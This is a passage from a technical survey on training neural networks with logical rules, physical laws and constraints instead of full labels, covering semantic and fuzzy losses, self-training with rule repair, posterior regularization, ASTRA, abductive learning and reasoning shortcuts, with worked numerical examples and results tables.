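In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data for Entity-Relation Extraction through Probabilistic Constraint Satisfaction*, Ahmed, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied the same loss to text. Their rules state which types of entity each relation accepts. For example, "kill" needs two people, and "lives in" needs a person and a place. An answer counted as correct only if the relation and both entity types were right. Semantic loss raised F1 from 4.9 to 12.9 with three labels per class, and from 33.0 to 38.8 with 75.

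Their worked example also illustrates a weakness. For the sentence "Oswald shot JFK", an imagined network gives Oswald a 0.3 probability of being a person and JFK 0.1, with places as the alternative. It gives "kill" 0.6 and "lives in" 0.4. The rules allow only two readings:

- a person kills a person: 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.018
- a person lives in a place: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.108

The loss is about 2.1. The second reading accounts for 86% of the allowed probability, so training on this sentence alone would make "lives in" more likely. Only training on other sentences that have labels can correct that.

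### Fuzzy logic and the wording of a rule

An older way to turn a rule into a loss is to replace each logical operator with arithmetic. In the product version of fuzzy logic, where truth is a number between 0 and 1, "a and b" becomes ab, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) described this version and two others, and showed that the product version, too, gives cross-entropy when the rule is a plain label.

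When a statement appears more than once in a rule, the product formulas can give different results for different wordings of the rule, because they treat its parts as independent even though the parts share the same outputs. For example, suppose the outputs are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the rule is "exactly one class". If the rule is written as "at least one class, and no two together", the formulas give 0.784 × 0.86 × 0.93 × 0.98 = 0.61. If it is written as "only class 1, or only class 2, or only class 3", they give 0.54. The exact probability is 0.582 in both cases.

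Other versions can fail completely. In Łukasiewicz logic, "a or b" is the sum of a and b, capped at 1, and "a and b" is a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The first wording of "exactly one class" then has a truth value of 1 whenever the outputs add up to 1, even if they are all equal, so there is nothing to learn from. Xu and colleagues had this problem when they tried to add a fuzzy baseline to the MNIST test. One of their two wordings always had the value 1, and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1.

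The choice of operators also affects what the network learns. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) found that some have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which stops training. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) reports that the combination that worked best in experiments used operators that are not logically related to each other, so it lost many of the equivalences of ordinary logic. Still, a fuzzy loss can be good enough. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, the product version scored 8.9 with three labels per class, about halfway between using no rules and using semantic loss. With 25 labels, it did slightly better than semantic loss.

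### The cost of the exact loss

Fuzzy losses are still used because their computation time grows only in proportion to the length of the formula, whereas the number of combinations to consider for the exact loss doubles with every additional statement. The usual remedy is to rewrite the formula in advance as a circuit of cases that cannot overlap, like the three cases for "exactly one class". A program then replaces "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition, and calculates the exact loss in time proportional to the size of the circuit. For some formulas, however, the circuit is extremely large.

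*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) proves that calculating the exact gradient is as hard as counting all the solutions of a formula, and that even approximating it with a guaranteed error is NP-hard, so a general shortcut is unlikely. Random sampling fails early in training because almost no draw satisfies the rule. If a formula over 30 statements has one solution and every output is 0.5, a draw has about a one-in-a-billion chance of satisfying it. Sampling becomes practical as the outputs approach 0 or 1, but in the worst case only once nearly all of them are right.

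Maene and colleagues also tested fast approximations on formulas from a solution-counting competition. They measured how closely the direction of each approximate gradient matched that of the exact one, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The product version of fuzzy logic scored 0.54 to 0.64, while sampling with 10,000 draws scored under 0.04. On 33 of the easier formulas, none of the fast methods consistently found outputs that satisfied the rules. Competition formulas are meant to be difficult, though, and the product version scored 0.92 on a set of traffic rules for self-driving cars.

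A method that needs little compute can also do well when the rules allow simple deductions. *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (Yang, Lee and Park, 2022) rounds the network's outputs to 0 or 1, penalizes the clauses that the rounded outputs violate, and calculates gradients as if the rounding had not happened. Another loss term penalizes outputs that do not reflect the immediate consequences of known facts, such as a given 9 in Sudoku ruling out another 9 in the same row.

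Yang and colleagues trained a network on about 56,000 Sudoku puzzles without their solutions. It solved 93.7% of test boards when it filled in one cell at a time, while the same network trained on the solutions solved 23.3%. A method that called a logic solver reached 66.5% and took 16 times as long to train. Sudoku suits this approach unusually well because the rules and the given digits together allow only one solution, so they amount to a label. On another set of puzzles with fewer given digits, the network solved 27.4%.

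### Learning from physical laws

Stewart and Ermon (2017), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, used equations as constraints. They filmed a pillow in 65 throws and trained a network to report its height in each frame. They gave it no labeled heights. The height of a thrown object at time t is

y = y₀ + v₀t − ½gt²

where y₀ and v₀ are its unknown starting height and upward speed, and g is 9.8 m/s². For every five consecutive frames, the training program fitted the best parabola with this fixed curvature to the network's five answers. The loss was the total distance between the answers and the parabola. (The paper prints the last term without the ½, which would change the scale of the heights but not the correlations below.)

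On new images, the network's heights had a correlation of 90.1% with hand-marked heights, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on such labels. The method works because the curvature is fixed. If the network gave the same height for every frame, its answers would lie on a flat line, which does not fit a parabola with that curvature.

The path of a person walking at constant speed has no such curvature. The rule requires only that the positions lie on a straight line, so a network that gives the same answer for every frame satisfies it perfectly. Stewart and Ermon found that, without a safeguard, the network always learned to do this. They added a reward for answers that vary across frames and, because that reward alone would push the answers towards infinity, a penalty for answers outside the range from 0 to 10. The correlation was then 95.4%, compared with 80.5% for a supervised network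 that had overfitted. But there were only 11 walks, the test frames came from the same walks as the training frames, and the researchers rescaled the answers to fit each walk before measuring the correlation.

Stewart and Ermon's last experiment used a logical rule about cartoon characters, that if Peach is in the picture, so is Mario. A network can satisfy this rule by always answering that both are present. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a network satisfies the rule "if the rotated image is a 9, the original is a 6" by never answering 9. Stewart and Ermon needed three extra loss terms, which favored answers that stayed the same when the picture was flipped, varied between pictures and used all the allowed combinations. They also had to make the network base each answer on a single small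 region of the picture. The network then described the 128 test pictures correctly, but removing any of the three terms made learning fail. The researchers had to design these terms instead of labeling training pictures, and they still needed some labels to know when they had succeeded.

### Penalizing violations or forbidding them

A constraint can also be applied after training, by discarding the forbidden answers and choosing among the rest. Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, compared the two approaches mathematically. Let R be the average probability that a model gives to wrong answers and V the average probability that it gives to forbidden ones. Training with a penalty minimizes R + ρV, where ρ is the weight of the penalty. The resulting model's R exceeds the lowest achievable R by at most

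ρ × (V of the most accurate model − lowest achievable V)

If the most accurate model puts 5% of its probability on forbidden answers, another model puts none there, and ρ is 0.5, the penalty can reduce accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points. This bias can occur even if the rule has no exceptions. For example, a network that is bad at recognizing termination clauses can lower its penalty by rarely predicting them. The bias is small if the network is flexible enough to be both accurate and consistent with the rule. But the penalty also rules out models that often break the rule. Unlabeled examples are enough to identify those models, so labels are needed only to choose among the rest.

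The rule can instead be enforced at prediction time, by discarding the combinations it forbids and rescaling the rest. In the contract example, the allowed combinations had a total probability of 0.552, so dividing by 0.552 multiplies the probability of each by 1.81. If the correct combination is among them, its cross-entropy loss falls by 0.59, which equals the semantic loss. Wang and colleagues proved that this holds on average for any rule without exceptions, so enforcement can help most with models that break the rule most. The prediction can still be wrong. In the example, the most likely remaining combination is "not A, not B, fair", which would be incorrect if the sentence did permit termination at will.

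Strict enforcement gives every forbidden answer a probability of zero, which is risky if the rule has exceptions, as the contract rule does. Softer enforcement only lowers the scores of those answers. Wang and colleagues showed that some degree of softer enforcement reduces the cross-entropy loss if and only if the model breaks the rule more often than the true labels do.

The same risk applies when a language model writes the rules. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, had language models translate task descriptions into logical formulas, and found the results often similar to those of human experts. They point out that if a formula excludes a correct answer, a network that enforces it can never give that answer, whereas a penalty only biases training.

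Ahmed and colleagues tried the two approaches separately and together. The table gives F1 for complete relations, by the number of labels per class.

| Use of the rules | 3 labels | 10 labels | 25 labels | 75 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 13.7 | 21.6 | 33.0 |
| Enforced at prediction | 7.6 | 18.9 | 26.5 | 37.4 |
| Semantic loss in training | 12.9 | 24.6 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| Both | 14.0 | 25.6 | 31.9 | 42.0 |

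On this measure, the loss was better than enforcement, especially with few labels. But when Ahmed and colleagues scored relations and entities separately and averaged the results, enforcement alone beat the loss alone at every number of labels, scoring 49.3 to 44.3 with three labels. Using both beat using either alone on both measures, so choosing between them matters less if enforcement is practical.

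### Relational rules for image segmentation

Segmentation means assigning a class to every pixel of an image, so labeling images by hand is unusually laborious. *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (Colamonaco, Florea and Maene, 2026) replaces full labels with two quicker kinds of annotation, boxes around objects and scribbles across them, and adds rules about what these imply. Under these rules, each row and column of a tightly fitting box must contain at least one pixel of the object, and everything outside the boxes is background.

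Other rules relate pixels to each other and need no annotation. Each pixel should share its class with at least one neighbor, and two adjacent pixels in the same patch of similar color should have the same class. An image has far too many pixels to compute the exact loss, so Colamonaco and colleagues used the product version of fuzzy logic.

They used this loss to adjust the Segment Anything Model, a general segmentation model trained on a billion masks (outlines of objects). The adjusted model then labeled the training images, and a second network learned from these pseudo-labels. On Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs, the pseudo-labels scored 94.5%, measured as the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. The original model scored 91.8% when given the same boxes and scribbles as prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on these annotations, without the rules,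 lowered the score to 88.4%.

Removing the rule about patches of similar color lowered the score most, by 3.5 points. Removing the scribbles lowered it by 2.8, and no other rule contributed more than 0.7. With boxes as the only annotation, the rules raised the score only from 91.5% to 91.7%.

The second network scored 89.1% on the test images, while the same network trained on full human labels scored 86.1%. Colamonaco and colleagues suspect this is partly because the human labels contain mistakes, and they show examples where the pseudo-labels follow thin structures that the annotators missed. The Segment Anything Model's earlier training must also have helped, so the result does not show that rules and scribbles alone can replace full labels. An older network scored slightly lower with pseudo-labels (78.5%) than with full labels (79.7%).

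Expert knowledge mattered more on retinal scans, where the task is to outline the optic disc and the cup inside it. Both are roughly elliptical, so Colamonaco and colleagues added a rule that the corners of a box do not belong to the object. Removing that rule lowered the score on the training images from 77.9% to 32.5%.

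## Self-training with rules that correct the model's own labels

The segmentation network at the end of the last section learned from pseudo-labels that another model produced after training on rules. In self-training, a model learns from its own pseudo-labels. A developer trains the model on a few expert labels, has it label a large pool of unlabeled examples, retrains it on those labels, and repeats the labeling and retraining. Before each retraining, a program can check the new labels against rules and drop or repair the ones that break them.

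### How a mistake feeds itself

Suppose a model has trained on 20 sentences from online contracts, and by chance every one that mentioned "notice" was fair. It then wrongly gives a sentence about termination "without prior notice" a 90% probability of being fair. Plain self-training uses that prediction as a training label, so the next model gives "notice" more weight and labels more such sentences fair. Keeping only confident labels doesn't help, because the model is confident in this wrong label.

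Self-training often works anyway, since most of the labels are right and the unlabeled text contains useful words that the labeled text lacks. *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning* (Chang, Ratinov and Roth, 2007) tested it on splitting bibliographic citations into fields such as author, title and date. Self-training raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.9% with 5 labeled citations but lowered it from 86.1% to 80.7% with 300, presumably because the model's own labels for 1,000 more citations were worse than the 300 it started with. It also lowered the accuracy of the MNIST network in the last section by about 6 points.

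### One repair, done two ways

Suppose a lawyer has marked a sentence as unfair without giving the reason. To keep the example small, let the rule be that a sentence is unfair if and only if A (termination at will) or B (unilateral change) holds. The model gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.3, so the four combinations have these weights:

- neither: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- A only: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28
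- B only: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- both: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

Plain self-training would label the sentence "neither", the most likely combination, but the rule forbids that label for an unfair sentence. Dropping the sentence would waste the lawyer's verdict. A hard repair picks the most likely combination that the rule allows, "A only". A soft repair keeps all three allowed combinations and divides each one's weight by their total, 0.58. This raises the probability of A to 0.40/0.58 = 0.69 and of B to 0.30/0.58 = 0.52.

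The hard repair turns a slight preference for A, 0.4 against 0.3 for B, into a label that marks A as certain and B as absent. If the sentence is really a change clause, both parts of the label are wrong, and retraining on it will strengthen the model's preference for A.

The long-run effect of the soft repair depends on the rule. If retraining reproduces the repaired probabilities exactly, each round under the rule "A or B" divides both probabilities by the same number, so their ratio stays at 4 to 3 while A rises toward 1 and B toward 0.75. Under a rule requiring exactly one of the two, the probability of A would be 0.61, 0.71, 0.85 and 0.97 after the first four rounds. The model would become nearly certain of A, even though its only evidence for A over B would be its own initial guess.

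### Constraint-driven learning: keep the best allowed labeling

Chang and colleagues built their method on hard repair. It takes a few labeled texts, a pool of unlabeled ones and a list of rules with penalties. Their model was a hidden Markov model, which labels a text word by word and considers only the current word and the previous label. Such a model cannot represent a rule like "each field appears at most once", so the program applies the rules from outside, by giving each possible labeling the score

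log-probability under the model − (ρ₁d₁ + ρ₂d₂ + …)

Here dᵢ is roughly the number of words at which the labeling breaks rule i, and ρᵢ is the penalty per violation. For citations, the penalty for one violation was equivalent to a 10,000-fold drop in probability.

The program searches for the best-scoring labeling of every unlabeled text and trains a new model on the results. It then averages the new model with the original one, at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, to limit drift, and repeats the cycle five times. In one citation, a model trained on 30 examples split a title in two and labeled the "C" of "C programming language" as the editor. Once the program allowed a new field to start only after punctuation, the same model labeled the citation correctly, so retraining could use those labels.

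The table gives the percentage of words and punctuation marks labeled correctly, with and without the rules at prediction time.

| Training | 20 labels | 20 labels, rules at prediction | 300 labels | 300 labels, rules at prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 70.1 | 81.1 | 86.1 | 92.5 |
| Self-training | 72.4 | 82.4 | 80.7 | 89.6 |
| Self-training with averaging | 75.0 | 84.0 | 87.1 | 93.4 |
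| Averaging and rules in the loop | 79.6 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 93.6 |

A model trained on 20 labels, with rules used in both training and prediction, matched one trained on 300 labels without rules. Most of that gain comes from applying the rules at prediction, which adds 11 points without any self-training. Averaged self-training adds another 2.9 points, and using the rules in the self-training loop adds 2.1 more. The rules can also be used with 300 labels, but including them in the loop then adds almost nothing.

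Penalizing rule violations instead of forbidding them also helped. In apartment advertisements, fields usually change at punctuation or a new line, but not always. With 100 labeled advertisements, strictly enforcing the rules at prediction raised accuracy from 76.3% to 78.7%, while a mild penalty raised it to 80.6%.

### Posterior regularization: move the probabilities as little as possible

Choosing one labeling discards the model's uncertainty. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, keep it by repairing the whole distribution. Their method takes a model that gives each labeling y a probability p(y), a list φ(y) of quantities to control, and an upper bound on the average of each quantity. It then finds the distribution q that meets the bounds and is closest to p, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The answer always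 has the form

q(y) = p(y) exp(−λ·φ(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and λ holds one number per constraint. A constraint that p already satisfies with room to spare gets λ = 0 and changes nothing. The model then trains on q, and the two steps repeat. The objective is the model's fit to the data minus the distance from p to the nearest allowed distribution, and Ganchev and colleagues prove that no round can lower it.

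The soft repair is the special case in which φ is 1 for a forbidden combination and 0 for an allowed one, and the average of φ must be 0. λ then grows without limit, and only the allowed combinations have nonzero probability.

The lawyer could also set a weaker constraint for the unfair sentence, requiring only that the expected number of reasons, currently 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, be at least 1. The formula then multiplies the odds of A and of B by 1.87, which gives A a probability of 0.555 and B a probability of 0.445. The expected number is now 1, but "neither" still has a probability of about 0.25, so the constraint holds on average and can still fail for the sentence. But the calculation takes little compute, because a count is a sum over the parts of a labeling, so q keeps the structure of p and the model's usual algorithms still work on it.

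Constraints on averages can also express knowledge that doesn't determine the label of any single sentence. For example, a lawyer may know that termination clauses make up about 2% of the sentences in the contract collection. The lawyer can require the model's average predicted probability for that label to match this figure, without identifying the clauses.

Generalized expectation criteria use the same kind of knowledge but penalize the model's averages directly, with no separate q. The gradient then depends on how every constraint varies with every feature of the model, and Ganchev and colleagues note that this usually squares the running time for sequence models. Bellare, Druck and McCallum (2012) brought back an auxiliary distribution to avoid this slowdown and reported comparable accuracy. Their objective is the same as that of a version of posterior regularization that uses penalties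 instead of strict bounds. Constraint-driven learning is close to that version, but restricts q to a single labeling.

### ASTRA: learn when to trust each rule

In these methods, a rule has the same strength wherever it applies. But a rule that assigns questions containing "when" to the numeric type is right about "When was Shakespeare born?" and wrong about "When would such a rule be justified?" Karamanolakis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Training with Weak Supervision*, present a system called ASTRA that learns the difference. It takes a few expert labels, many unlabeled examples and a set of labeling functions, and trains two networks:

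1. The student trains on the expert labels and then labels every unlabeled example, including those on which all the rules abstain.
2. The teacher merges the student's answer with the votes of the rules that apply, giving each source a trust between 0 and 1 that depends on the example.
3. The student retrains on the merged labels and the expert labels, and the cycle repeats until the results settle.

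If m rules apply to an example, the teacher's label is

q = (a₁q₁ + … + a_m q_m + a_S p + a_u u) / (m + 1)

where the q's on the right are the rules' votes, p is the student's answer, u is an even split over the classes, and the a's are the weights. Any trust that the rules and the student do not receive goes to the even split. Suppose one rule votes unfair with a trust of 0.9, and the student gives "unfair" a probability of 0.3 with a trust of 0.5. The even split gets the remaining 0.6, and the merged probability of "unfair" is (0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5)/2 = 0.675.

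Training on the expert labels teaches the network to give a source less weight on examples like those the source got wrong. On unlabeled examples, the training loss favors confident merged labels, so sources that agree gain weight. Two copies of one rule would therefore increase each other's weight, much as they do in a simple label model, and only the expert labels could correct this.

For the question "What currency do they use in Brazil?", both rules that applied gave the label "description". The teacher assigned both rules a trust of 0 and kept the student's label, "entity", which was correct.

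The table gives F1 for SMS, MIT-R and Spouse, and accuracy for the others, in percent. The Snorkel model also trained on the expert labels.

| Dataset | Expert labels | Rules | Coverage | Labels only | Self-training | Snorkel | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (question types) | 68 | 68 | 95% | 66.5 | 71.1 | 65.3 | 80.3 |
| SMS (spam) | 69 | 73 | 40% | 93.3 | 95.1 | 94.7 | 95.3 |
| YouTube (spam) | 100 | 10 | 87% | 91.0 | 92.5 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
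| CENSUS (income) | 83 | 83 | 100% | 75.8 | 78.6 | 79.1 | 83.1 |
| MIT-R (restaurant searches) | 1,842 | 15 | 14% | 74.7 | 72.3 | 75.6 | 76.9 |
| Spouse (married couples) | 100 | 9 | 25% | 47.9 | 51.4 | 49.2 | 62.3 |

ASTRA averaged 82.2, compared with 76.8 for plain self-training and 76.2 for Snorkel. Karamanolakis and colleagues also ran posterior regularization, which averaged 75.2, worse on these tasks than self-training without any rules. ASTRA's gains over self-training varied widely, from 9 to 11 points on classifying question types and identifying married couples to only 0.2 on detecting text-message spam, where 69 labels alone were nearly enough.

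The student's answers matter because the rules cover none of the labels for many examples, on average 40% of a dataset. In a separate comparison, removing the student's answers from the teacher lowered average accuracy from 88.1% to 85.3%. With only a tenth of the YouTube rules, ASTRA was 19 points ahead of Snorkel.

### Abductive learning: revise the concepts until the label follows

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation, such as from wet ground to rain overnight. *Abductive learning* (Zhou, 2019) gave its name to a loop that uses abduction to label concepts. The loop suits cases where each example has a final label but the concepts behind it are unlabeled, as with the sentence that a lawyer marked unfair without giving a reason.

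The inputs are examples with final labels, a knowledge base of rules, and a model that predicts concepts. The model is usually first trained on some labeled data, as in *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to genetics. For each example, the model predicts the concepts, and a logic program checks whether the final label follows from them. If it doesn't, the program lists every set of concepts that would imply the label and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. The model then trains on the revised concepts, and the process repeats. The output is a concept model that works together with the rules.

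In *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues applied this approach to images of handwritten equations. Their system learned to read the symbols while working out the unknown operations. It could then handle equations longer than those in its training data.

The list of possible explanations can be long. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of four images that form two two-digit numbers with a sum of 86. The correct reading is 13 + 73, but every pair from 0 + 86 to 86 + 0 fits, so 86 of the 87 candidates are wrong. To shorten the list, the method introduces the rules in phases. A program groups the rules by the concepts they depend on and puts the simpler groups first. In each phase, the model trains only on examples that involve the concepts introduced so far.

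On sums of two four-digit numbers whose digits were replaced by small photographs, phasing raised accuracy from 73.1% to 76.3% and cut training time from 254 to 133 minutes. On one-digit sums, it was slower than the ordinary loop. It helped most on chessboards labeled only with whether any piece attacks another, where each yes-or-no label has many possible explanations. Accuracy on that task rose from 73.8% to 86.8%. On 687 criminal judgments, F1 for the sentencing factors rose by only about 0.01. The phased version chooses examples by their concepts and moves on once the model predicts every concept more accurately than chance. Both steps seem to require some labeled concepts, so the phased version may use labels that the ordinary loop doesn't have.

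### When some of the rules are wrong

The abductive loop treats its rules as true, so a wrong rule can produce wrong concept labels for every example it applies to. *Safe Abductive Learning in the Presence of Inaccurate Rules* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) gives each doubtful rule a weight between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. A set of concepts scores 1 minus the product of (1 − weight) over the rules it is compatible with. Initially, for two digits with a result of 4, the reading "2 and 2" scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 because it fits both addition and multiplication, while a reading that fits only one of them scores 0.5. Training adjusts the network and the weights together, and afterwards a rule counts as correct if its weight is at least 0.5.

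In one test, the answers were sums of two handwritten digits, but the knowledge base also contained subtraction, multiplication and division. The weighted method reached 99.0% accuracy, compared with 20.8% for the original abductive method and 96.8% for a network that used no rules. In another test, the models judged from a picture of a finished tic-tac-toe board whether "x" had won. The researchers mixed the eight real winning lines with up to 60 random ones. The weighted method stayed accurate, while its competitors fell below the network without rules. The researchers report that the method tolerates at least twice as many wrong rules as right ones.

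Random winning lines are easy to detect, though, because many labeled boards contradict them. A rule that fails only in rare cases would be much harder to detect. On a more realistic task, identifying what the parties to a Chinese lawsuit disagree about, the method used 1,000 labeled sentences, 2,000 unlabeled ones and 166 rules of uncertain accuracy. It scored an F1 of 70.7, compared with 69.7 for training on the labeled sentences alone.

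### Which explanation wins when several fit

Even perfect rules can allow several explanations, and the self-training loop has to settle on one. *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* (Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues, 2023) studies the simplest case, in which a network chooses one of 100 outputs and the training label allows any of three. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the three outputs' total probability. The paper proves that training on this loss alone favors the allowed output that starts with the highest probability, until that output has all the probability. Its alternative loss raises the total while keeping the ratios between the allowed outputs fixed, so that the choice between them can depend on other training examples.

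An if-then rule can also change the model's prediction for its condition more than the prediction for its conclusion. With the product version of fuzzy logic, the rule "if A, then unfair" pushes the probability of "unfair" up in proportion to the probability of A, and pushes the probability of A down in proportion to the probability of "fair". If an unlabeled sentence has a 2% probability of A and an 8% probability of being unfair, the downward push on A is 46 times as strong as the upward push on "unfair". Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Differentiable Reasoning*, found that updates against the condition often dominated training. They compare this to the raven paradox in philosophy, in which every non-black thing that isn't a raven counts as evidence that all ravens are black.

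The most detailed analysis, *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (Gao and Jiang, 2026), examines the soft version of the abductive loop. It shows that a soft repair followed by one training step changes the model in the same direction as a step on the semantic loss. The two approaches therefore share an ambiguity, and how it is resolved depends on the details of training.

One experiment used 24 photographs of cats and birds, sorted into six groups of four, and revealed only the number of cats in each group. These counts allow 9,216 labelings. For each of 24 combinations of images and starting model, four versions of the model were trained that differed only in how a correction to one image carried over to the others. All 96 runs satisfied every count, but no two versions from the same starting model and images ended with the same labeling, and 93 runs mislabeled at least one image.

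Ordinary training had the same problem. Gao and Jiang trained full networks on 1,024 images with two standard optimizers, SGD and Adam. In all 28 pairs of runs where both satisfied the counts, the two labelings differed, typically on about 90 images. Each additional percent of mislabeled training images lowered accuracy on new images by about one percentage point, compared with a network trained on the true labels.

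They also proved that the model's labels become permanent, right or wrong, once the probability that they satisfy all the rules, called the legal evidence, exceeds one half. The proof assumes that any two allowed labelings differ in at least two places, that the network's features are fixed, and that each training step is small enough and uses all the data. To change a label, the model must pass through a point where it gives both values a probability of one half. Whatever the other labels are, at most one of those values can complete an allowed labeling, so the legal evidence at that point is at most one half. Small enough training steps never lower the legal evidence, so a model that has passed one half cannot reach that point. In the experiment with 24 photographs, none of 288 attempts to redirect training after the legal evidence had passed one half changed any label.

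The rule requiring exactly one of A and B meets the condition on labelings, because "A only" and "B only" differ in two places. Its legal evidence rises from 0.46 to 0.52 after one soft repair. The original rule, "A or B", doesn't meet the condition, because "A only" and "both" differ only in B.

Training can go wrong even if only one labeling fits all the counts. Gao and Jiang put each of 256 images into one pair of the same animal and eight mixed pairs. A same-animal pair has a cat count of 0 or 2, which reveals both labels, but a mixed pair's count of 1 does not reveal which image is the cat. The program corrected the labels for each pair separately, so if the model tended to swap cats and birds, every mixed pair reinforced the swap and only the same-animal pairs opposed it. When the mixed pairs made up 98% of the loss, 25 of 96 runs ended with all 256 labels reversed, which violated every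 same-animal count. At 90%, all 96 runs recovered every label.

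## When a partial rule set determines the label and when it does not

The cat counts at the end of the last section were consistent with 9,216 labelings, so longer training could not have identified the right one. Anyone about to rely on a set of rules would want to know in advance whether the rules, the unlabeled data and perhaps the final labels allow only one reading of the concepts.

A reading maps what is really in an example to what the model outputs for its concepts. If only one reading fits the rules and labels, the concepts are identifiable, and a model that fits the rules and labels perfectly must have learned them. If several readings fit, the model can learn a reasoning shortcut, which is a wrong reading that satisfies every rule and still gives the right final labels.

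### Pedestrians and red lights

The usual example is a self-driving car. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin et al., 2026) describes a network that predicts from dashcam images whether there is a pedestrian and whether there is a red light. A fixed rule maps these two concepts to an action, stopping the car if and only if at least one of them is present. The training images have labels for the action but not for the concepts.

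If the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a network that outputs "red light" for every pedestrian still gets every action right. It is just as accurate on new images, and neither more data nor cleaner data would expose the confusion. The confusion causes errors when the same network is used with a different rule. For example, an ambulance allowed to cross red lights in an emergency would then drive on when there are people in the road.

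Something similar could happen with contracts. If the European Court of Justice declared unilateral change clauses fair, a developer might keep the trained model and change the rule to "unfair if and only if the clause allows termination at will". A model that had swapped the two concepts would then flag the change clauses and pass the termination clauses.

Marconato and colleagues state that the final labels are as accurate with a shortcut as without one, so a shortcut does no harm as long as nobody reuses or inspects the concepts.

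### Counting the readings of a contract rule

Suppose the rule is that a sentence is unfair if and only if A or B holds, and the lawyer has labeled every sentence fair or unfair without giving reasons. There are four kinds of sentence: neither, A only, B only and both. Assume the model gives the same output for all sentences of one kind, but that output can be any combination of A and B.

For a fair sentence, the model must output "neither". For each of the three unfair kinds, it can output any of the three unfair pairs, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings. All 27 give perfect final labels, but only one is correct. Only four would still give perfect labels after the imagined court ruling.

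If M combinations of concepts lead to the same label, they multiply the number of readings by M^M. The contract collection has eight types of unfair clause, which can combine in 255 ways, and 255^255 has 614 digits.

Expert labels on the concepts quickly reduce the number of possible readings. If the lawyer marks one sentence as "A only", that settles the reading of that kind of sentence and leaves 9 readings overall. A label on a "B only" sentence leaves 3, and a label on a sentence with both leaves 1. Three labels are therefore enough if the model treats all sentences of one kind alike. A second label on the same kind of sentence rules out no further readings. With eight types of clause, the lawyer would need 255 labels, or eight if no sentence contained more than one type.

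Restricting the model can also rule out all but one reading, without any concept labels. Suppose the output for A can depend only on whether A holds, and the output for B only on whether B holds. The fair sentences then force both outputs to be "absent" when the concept is absent. The "A only" sentences force the output for A to be "present" when A is present, and the "B only" sentences do the same for B. This restriction is hard to impose on contracts because the network takes in the whole sentence, including any wording about the other concept.

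The restriction is also not enough for some rules. If a sentence were unfair when exactly one of A and B held, an unrestricted model would have 2² × 2² = 16 possible readings, and a restricted one would still have two. The wrong reading reverses every answer about A and B, which doesn't change whether exactly one of them holds. A single expert label for A or B would rule it out.

### Four factors behind the count

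Marconato and colleagues attribute the number of readings to the rules, the training data, the kind of model and the loss. A small arithmetic task adapted from theirs shows how each one matters. A network must learn to read handwritten digits from two sums. It is given images of a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. If the network reads each image separately, there are ten ways to make 9 and six ways to make 5, so 60 readings fit both sums.

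- **Rules.** If the answer were the two-digit number formed by the images (45 and 32) instead of their sum, only one reading would fit.
- **Data.** Two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, also leave only the right reading. The first settles the 5, which settles the 4 and the 3, and the 3 settles the 2.
- **Loss.** The developer can add a loss term that requires a second network to redraw each image from its digit. This excludes readings that give two different digits the same name, but 36 of the 60 have no such overlap.
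- **Model.** A network that sees both images at once has far more freedom. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of a network that reads every pair with a sum of 10 as an 8 and a 2.

If no sentence in the contracts contained A without B, even the restricted model could ignore A and still match every final label.

When the concept outputs are definite, fuzzy losses permit the same wrong readings as semantic loss and the abductive learning loop. Switching between the three methods therefore does not remove shortcuts by itself.

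Trained networks seem to make errors that the rules leave undetected. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained networks on arithmetic with handwritten digits and found 94 cases in which the digits were wrong but the answer was right. All 94 involved multiplication by zero, where misreading the other digit doesn't change the product. When Xu altered the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, the errors moved to 7. Each training run produced an average of 9.4 such errors, compared with the 6.2 Xu would expect if the networks misread each digit independently, so chance misreadings probably explain many but not all of them.

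### Conditions that guarantee learning

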